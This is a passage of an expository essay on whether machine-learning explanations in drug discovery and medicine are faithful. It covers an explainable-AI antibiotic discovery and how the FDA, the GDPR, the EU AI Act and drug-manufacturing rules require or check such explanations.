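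Matuszek and colleagues stress that hand-built networks can't show how often these failures happen in trained ones. Researchers usually test trained models by deleting the atoms or fragments given the most credit for a forecast. *BiScale-GTR* (2026) reports that this markedly worsened forecasts on four sets of molecules, including one on toxicity. But deleting any sizeable piece of a molecule may worsen forecasts, and what remains may not be a possible molecule. A fairer test checks whether these deletions worsen forecasts more than random ones do. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) made this comparison for eight graph models, though not for drug binding, and only a few consistently beat random deletion.

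Much of the evidence that reassures chemists is about whether an explanation looks plausible. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (April 2026), four attribution methods often picked the same atoms, which tended to touch the protein. All four methods use gradients, so they could make the same errors. They might also pick the atoms that touch the protein even if the model ignored the protein, because drugs for one protein often share the fragment that binds to it.

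Published cases of a chemical explanation misleading a drug project are hard to find, perhaps because few teams write up leads that failed. *Accurate and generalizable protein-ligand binding affinity prediction with geometric deep learning* (2025) contains a small example of how it could happen. The paper describes a drug whose binding was "underpredicted" and attributes this to the model's failure to account for atoms that connect to the protein through water. But the model forecast 5.41 and the true value was 4.09. On the usual scale, where each point means binding ten times as tight, the model overestimated the binding about twentyfold. Overlooking a helpful contact would normally cause an underestimate. The explanation sounds sensible to a reader who doesn't check the numbers, though the mistake may be only a slip and had no reported consequences.

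Language models that give written chemical reasons may have a similar weakness. *ChemExplain* (2026) asks them which visible feature of a molecule best explains a chemical effect, with four options that could all contribute. GPT-5.4 made 80–90% fewer mistakes in reading the structure or recalling chemistry than ChemVLM, a weaker model built for chemistry, but only 38% fewer in choosing the main cause.

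### A class of antibiotics

The best-known discovery made with such explanations is an antibiotic class that Felix Wong, Erica Zheng and colleagues reported in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024). They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus* and which poisoned human cells. They then trained graph networks on the results and used the networks to forecast both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.

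For compounds forecast to have high antibiotic activity and low toxicity, the team looked for the fragment responsible for the activity forecast. A search algorithm cut pieces off the molecule and reran the network on what was left, until it found a small fragment that the network still rated as a likely antibiotic. Compounds that shared the same fragment formed a possible new class.

The team then tested 283 compounds, and the ones that worked were concentrated in the classes identified from the fragments. One class was effective against MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics, and the bacteria didn't readily become resistant to it. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, treatment reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold. This result is promising, but the compounds are still far from being a medicine for people.

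*Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, a September 2026 review, presents the study as proof that models in drug discovery can achieve "good interpretability". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the fragments were a good guide to which compounds would work. Rerunning the network on each fragment gives better evidence of what it used than a coloured drawing does, but a fragment on its own may be unlike anything in the training data. Chemists might also have found the same class if they had grouped the highest-scoring compounds by shared structure, without asking why the network favoured them.

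The fragment also did not show how the drug works, so researchers had to investigate that in the laboratory. Wong told the Broad Institute, in *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, that the compounds seem to disrupt the difference in charge and acidity across bacterial membranes, which bacteria need to produce energy.

### What a wrong explanation costs

If the fragments had been misleading, Wong's team would have wasted money on some compounds and time testing them, but no patient would have received the wrong treatment. That can happen when a heat map misleads a doctor. A drug candidate has to pass tests on cells, animals and volunteers before doctors can prescribe it, even if researchers are wrong about which fragment makes it active.

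*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* warns that modelling errors can misdirect a project and waste considerable time and money. For example, a chemist who keeps the wrong fragment may spend months making variations on it.

An experiment must also be able to prove the explanation wrong. If a compound with the coloured fragment kills bacteria, the forecast was right, but another part of the molecule may be responsible. The chemist learns more by also making a similar compound without the fragment and testing whether the activity disappears. *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry*, a June 2026 review, likewise cautions that a model's attention patterns aren't direct proof of a mechanism and need chemical validation.

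Experiments reveal false leads much more readily than missed ones, because researchers test only the compounds they select. Wong's team tested 283 of about 12 million compounds. If the networks or the fragments led the team to reject a better antibiotic, it is among the millions that nobody tested.

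## Laws and regulators that ask for explanations

Most rules that require explanations of medical forecasts state who must explain what to whom, but not how to check that the explanation matches what the model computed. Chemists can check an explanation by making a molecule and testing it, but regulators rarely arrange an equivalent check. In the United States, providing an explanation can even help exempt software from medical device regulation.

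### An American exemption for software that doctors can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must use ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single blood test results. It must support a health professional's judgment instead of replacing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

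The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on these conditions in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026 with a new final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, so developers may meet the law in other ways.

Models that examine X-rays, moles or tissue slides fail the first condition whatever explanation comes with them. Under the guidance, software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device. The exemption therefore matters mostly for less urgent recommendations based on patients' records.

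The fourth condition makes good sense for some of this software. One of the FDA's examples is software that matches a patient's records to clinical guidelines and lists treatments for kidney failure. The doctor can see which guideline the software applied, how the patient meets its criteria and whether any information was missing. Here the explanation is the actual basis of the recommendation, and the doctor can check it.

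Another example shows how the condition can give developers a reason to add an explanation to a black box. The software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and other records. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the doctor gets too little information about which inputs it uses, who was in the development and test data, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

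Nothing in the example suggests that the software's advice is bad. The developer could supply the missing information without changing any recommendations, and the software would then presumably qualify for the exemption. Details of the inputs and data would help a hospital judge whether the software suits its patients. A SHAP chart would be an obvious way to show the key variables, but the guidance describes no test of whether the model used the variables shown.

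Developers can decide that their software qualifies without asking the FDA, though they may ask first. The agency suggests that some of them test whether doctors can use the information. In a town hall recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that the agency has no specific recommendations for such tests but may request results if it doubts that software qualifies. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors caught. In Jabbour's trial, heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from biased models, so developers can't assume that doctors who see an explanation will catch the errors.

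The 2026 revision made the fourth condition more important. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's earlier guidance called for software to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Deoras confirmed that this can include a single risk score. One example is software that forecasts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software forecast problems in the next 24 hours, the FDA would still regulate it, because a doctor wouldn't have time to review the basis of the forecast.

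The FDA is right that an explanation is of little use to someone with no time to read it. But the guidance says little about why people might over-rely on software when they do have time, and its only citation on over-reliance is a 2004 conference paper about time-critical systems. The clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant study faced no emergency, yet bad advice made their choices worse.

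The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe, although Covington describes it as silent on AI. Deoras said that software using a large language model may qualify if it lets doctors review the basis of its recommendations. Citations to guidelines and published research seem to suit the FDA's preference for "well-understood and accepted sources". But when dermatology physicians switched from correct answers to CORA's wrong ones, they usually thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

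Losing the exemption doesn't guarantee a clinical trial either, but it does give the FDA a clearer role in checking the product.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The organisation responsible for the data must provide this information.

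The leading case is about credit. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and a court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

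A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "applied in practice" (cdbf.ch, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*). The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A complicated formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

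This comes closer than the FDA's guidance to requiring a faithful explanation, because a plausible account of some other procedure wouldn't describe the one the company applied. The ruling also provides a way for someone outside the company to check the explanation. If a company says disclosure would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. However, the CJEU didn't set a technical test of faithfulness, and a judge might need an expert to compare the explanation with the model.

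The Court's suggestion also avoids a problem with SHAP. In the invented model of death risk, subtracting the SHAP share for low blood pressure leaves a forecast of 27%, but rerunning the model with normal pressure gives 20%. Suppose the hospital monitors everyone with a forecast above 25% more closely, and a patient learns that someone recorded their normal blood pressure as low. If they relied on the SHAP chart, they would wrongly conclude that the mistake didn't affect the decision.

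The GDPR right probably covers few medical forecasts, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA may extend the right somewhat. The CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on the score when it decides. A hospital that gave places in a care programme to everyone above a certain score might fall under that rule, but a doctor who weighed the score against an examination probably wouldn't.

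### The AI Act, after the change of dates

The EU's AI Act contains several further duties to explain, but many don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The law's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

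The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists laws on regulated products, including medical devices.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The system's provider, usually its maker | Give the organisation using it enough information to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
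| 14 | The provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The same dates |
| 86 | The organisation using the system | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, though possibly without effect until December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates for Articles 13 and 14. Even after August 2028, many older medical models may be exempt from these duties. The amending law generally lets a company keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a 2027 model in 2029 without the information that would have to come with a new one.

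Article 13 is less strict about explanations than its general purpose suggests. In the European Commission's published version, *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but they must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable". That qualification is sensible, since nobody has a reliable explanation for every model. But the instructions must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which gives a provider some room to omit the results most likely to reveal group bias.

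Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. People who are aware of this tendency may still over-rely on the advice, and the article doesn't require a trial to test whether they can catch the system's mistakes.

Notified bodies, organisations that governments authorise to assess products before sale, usually check medical devices. The amending law keeps medical devices subject to the AI Act's main requirements, but the Commission may still limit some of these, including Articles 13 and 14. By August 2027 it must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that makers need not also meet certain duties in the Act.

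### Whether patients can use Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the decision, so on this point it is broader than the one in the GDPR.

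But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. A model that reads X-rays is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 doesn't apply to it. Annex III does list some medical systems, including those that prioritize emergency patients, as well as police tools that assess the risk of reoffending. If a system is both a medical device and listed in Annex III, the amending law clarifies that its maker should follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. That rule concerns approval before sale, so it shouldn't remove a patient's rights under Article 86.

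It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect, and only a court can settle the question. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the amended text does postpone the section that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply to any system before then. A patient could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to.

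The Article 86 right to an explanation also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, infers that Article 86 matters only when someone can't get an explanation under the GDPR. Many patients have no clear right under either law to an explanation of a model's part in a decision about them. If a doctor consults an X-ray model and then decides, the decision isn't solely automated, so the GDPR right probably doesn't apply. The model is a medical device outside Annex III, so Article 86 doesn't apply either. The patient can still ask the doctor to justify the decision, and national law may require an answer.

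Where Article 86 applies, the organisation must explain the decision, which isn't the same as explaining the model. A hospital might say that software placed the patient in a lower-priority group and that a nurse confirmed the placement after checking the patient's breathing. That could be more useful than a list of SHAP values. The article doesn't mention faithfulness, though an explanation that misdescribed the main elements of the decision would hardly be meaningful.

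### Manufacturing drugs and assessing their safety

Under rules for medicines, explanations go to specialists who have more time than a doctor on a ward. The draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, published for consultation in July 2025, covers AI in drug factories when its use directly affects patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. An example would be a camera system that rejects vials containing specks of glass.

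The draft requires manufacturers to record which features in the test data contributed to a decision, using techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. Staff must review those features before approving the test results, and inspectors can examine the records. For example, if the heat maps highlighted a reflection on the label instead of the glass, the manufacturer could investigate before any patient received the drug.

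This is a better use of feature attribution than showing it to a hurried doctor. The draft doesn't require evidence that the chosen method is faithful to the model, and some heat maps barely change when researchers scramble a network's weights. A factory can more easily check the system by putting glass in some vials, moving the labels on others and seeing which ones it rejects. The draft does require the model to perform at least as well in tests as the process it replaces.

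In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI evidence for drug decisions puts less emphasis on explanations. A company that uses a model to support a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality would have to show the agency that the model is credible for that purpose. How much evidence the company needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. The company would describe the model, its data and its performance, but wouldn't necessarily have to explain individual forecasts. The draft doesn't cover AI used in drug discovery.

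One of its examples resembles the pneumonia project. In it, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model forecasts which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose. The draft treats this as a high-risk use because the model alone would determine who stays for monitoring. Detailed performance tests would be essential, but if the training data came from participants who had all been closely monitored, the tests could miss a fault like the asthma rule, which an account of what the model had learned could help reveal.

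A much older rule covers models that forecast toxicity from a molecule's structure. In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five principles for models used in regulation. A model should have a clearly defined outcome, an unambiguous algorithm, a statement of which molecules it covers, suitable measures of performance and "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible". The person proposing the model supplies this evidence, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

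The fifth principle calls for more than a feature attribution. A chemist would have to connect the structures the model uses with a way they could cause harm, such as damaging DNA. This could reveal the flaw in a model like the ADRB2 network, which had a perfect AUC but didn't use the whole rule that determined its labels. The principle includes the words "if possible" because scientists often don't know the mechanism, so a model can be acceptable without such an explanation. An interpretation that someone writes after seeing the results may also be plausible without being correct.

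### Duties to explain and duties to show performance

If a law requires a company to report how often its model misses pneumonia in older patients, a high miss rate can keep the model off the market. A law that requires only an explanation, such as a SHAP chart, gives regulators no comparable basis for rejecting the model unless someone has decided in advance what a bad chart would look like.

Duties to test a model's performance can become a formality too. A company may choose favourable patients or test only on its own data. Outside evaluations of Epic's models found lower accuracy than the company had reported. Testing against hospital records would also have made the pneumonia model's rule about asthma look correct. But an outside team can repeat a performance test and compare the numbers. SHAP charts are harder to check this way, because two faithful charts of the same forecast may differ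 if they use different background patients.

The FDA's exemption combines the two duties. The agency's guidance recommends that developers describe the results of their clinical studies, including groups for whom the software is untested or less reliable. Such a description is probably more useful than a list of key variables. But the FDA doesn't routinely review those studies before doctors start using exempt software, so each hospital has to judge them itself.

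European law has recently made it easier to test AI systems for racial bias. Such tests usually require data on patients' race, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from outside parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Hospitals that use high-risk systems may do the same under similar conditions, but this part of the article doesn't oblige them to look for bias. Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias by comparing how ill Black and White patients were when they had the same score, which required data on race but no explanation of any forecast.

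### The charge of paper compliance

Critics suspect that organisations produce explanations to satisfy a rule, and that nobody uses or checks them. The rules do not prevent this. The FDA prescribes no standard test of whether doctors can review a recommendation properly, and a fluent but wrong explanation could count as "clear and meaningful" under Article 86.

In the best documented case of an organisation failing to explain itself adequately, a court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided the meaningful information the law required. One credit agency can't show how common such failures are. In medicine, He and colleagues' constrained explanations of insulin doses show that a developer can make an explanation more acceptable to its readers without making the model safer. Nothing suggests that He and colleagues meant to evade the law.

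Evidence that people ignore explanations comes mostly from experiments. In Jin and colleagues' study, most of the neurosurgeons declined most of the explanations but asked for them more often when they disagreed with the model. A hospital might find the same pattern if it recorded how often doctors opened each chart and whether they then changed their decisions.

Published counts of this kind are hard to find. The American exemption makes the problem harder to study, because developers who conclude that their software isn't a device don't have to apply to the FDA, so the agency has no complete list of exempt products. In Europe, companies have no record of complying with Articles 13 and 14 because those duties haven't started. The charge of paper compliance is plausible, but nobody has shown how common it is in medicine.

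Defenders reply that even an imperfect explanation gives people something to contest. The experience of the Austrian customer, who could point to a good credit score and a refusal that didn't fit it, supports them. Her persistence led to a ruling that other people can use. Without any right to information, she might have had only the refusal. An explanation can also reveal a mistake in someone's record, even if it describes the model poorly. A patient who has never had a heart attack can object to seeing "previous heart attack" on a list of factors without understanding SHAP.

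Winning the challenge may take more than finding a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez found one in his COMPAS assessment but couldn't prove that it had affected his score. The kind of information the CJEU suggested, showing how the result would change with different data, would have settled whether it had. A rough chart might have discouraged a valid complaint by making the mistake look unimportant.

Individual challenges are also a poor way to find group bias. A Black patient whom the cost model ranked too low would have seen an accurate list of diagnoses and past spending, with nothing obvious to dispute. To discover the bias, the patient would have had to compare many people's scores with their health, and neither the GDPR right nor Article 86 gives a patient access to other people's records.
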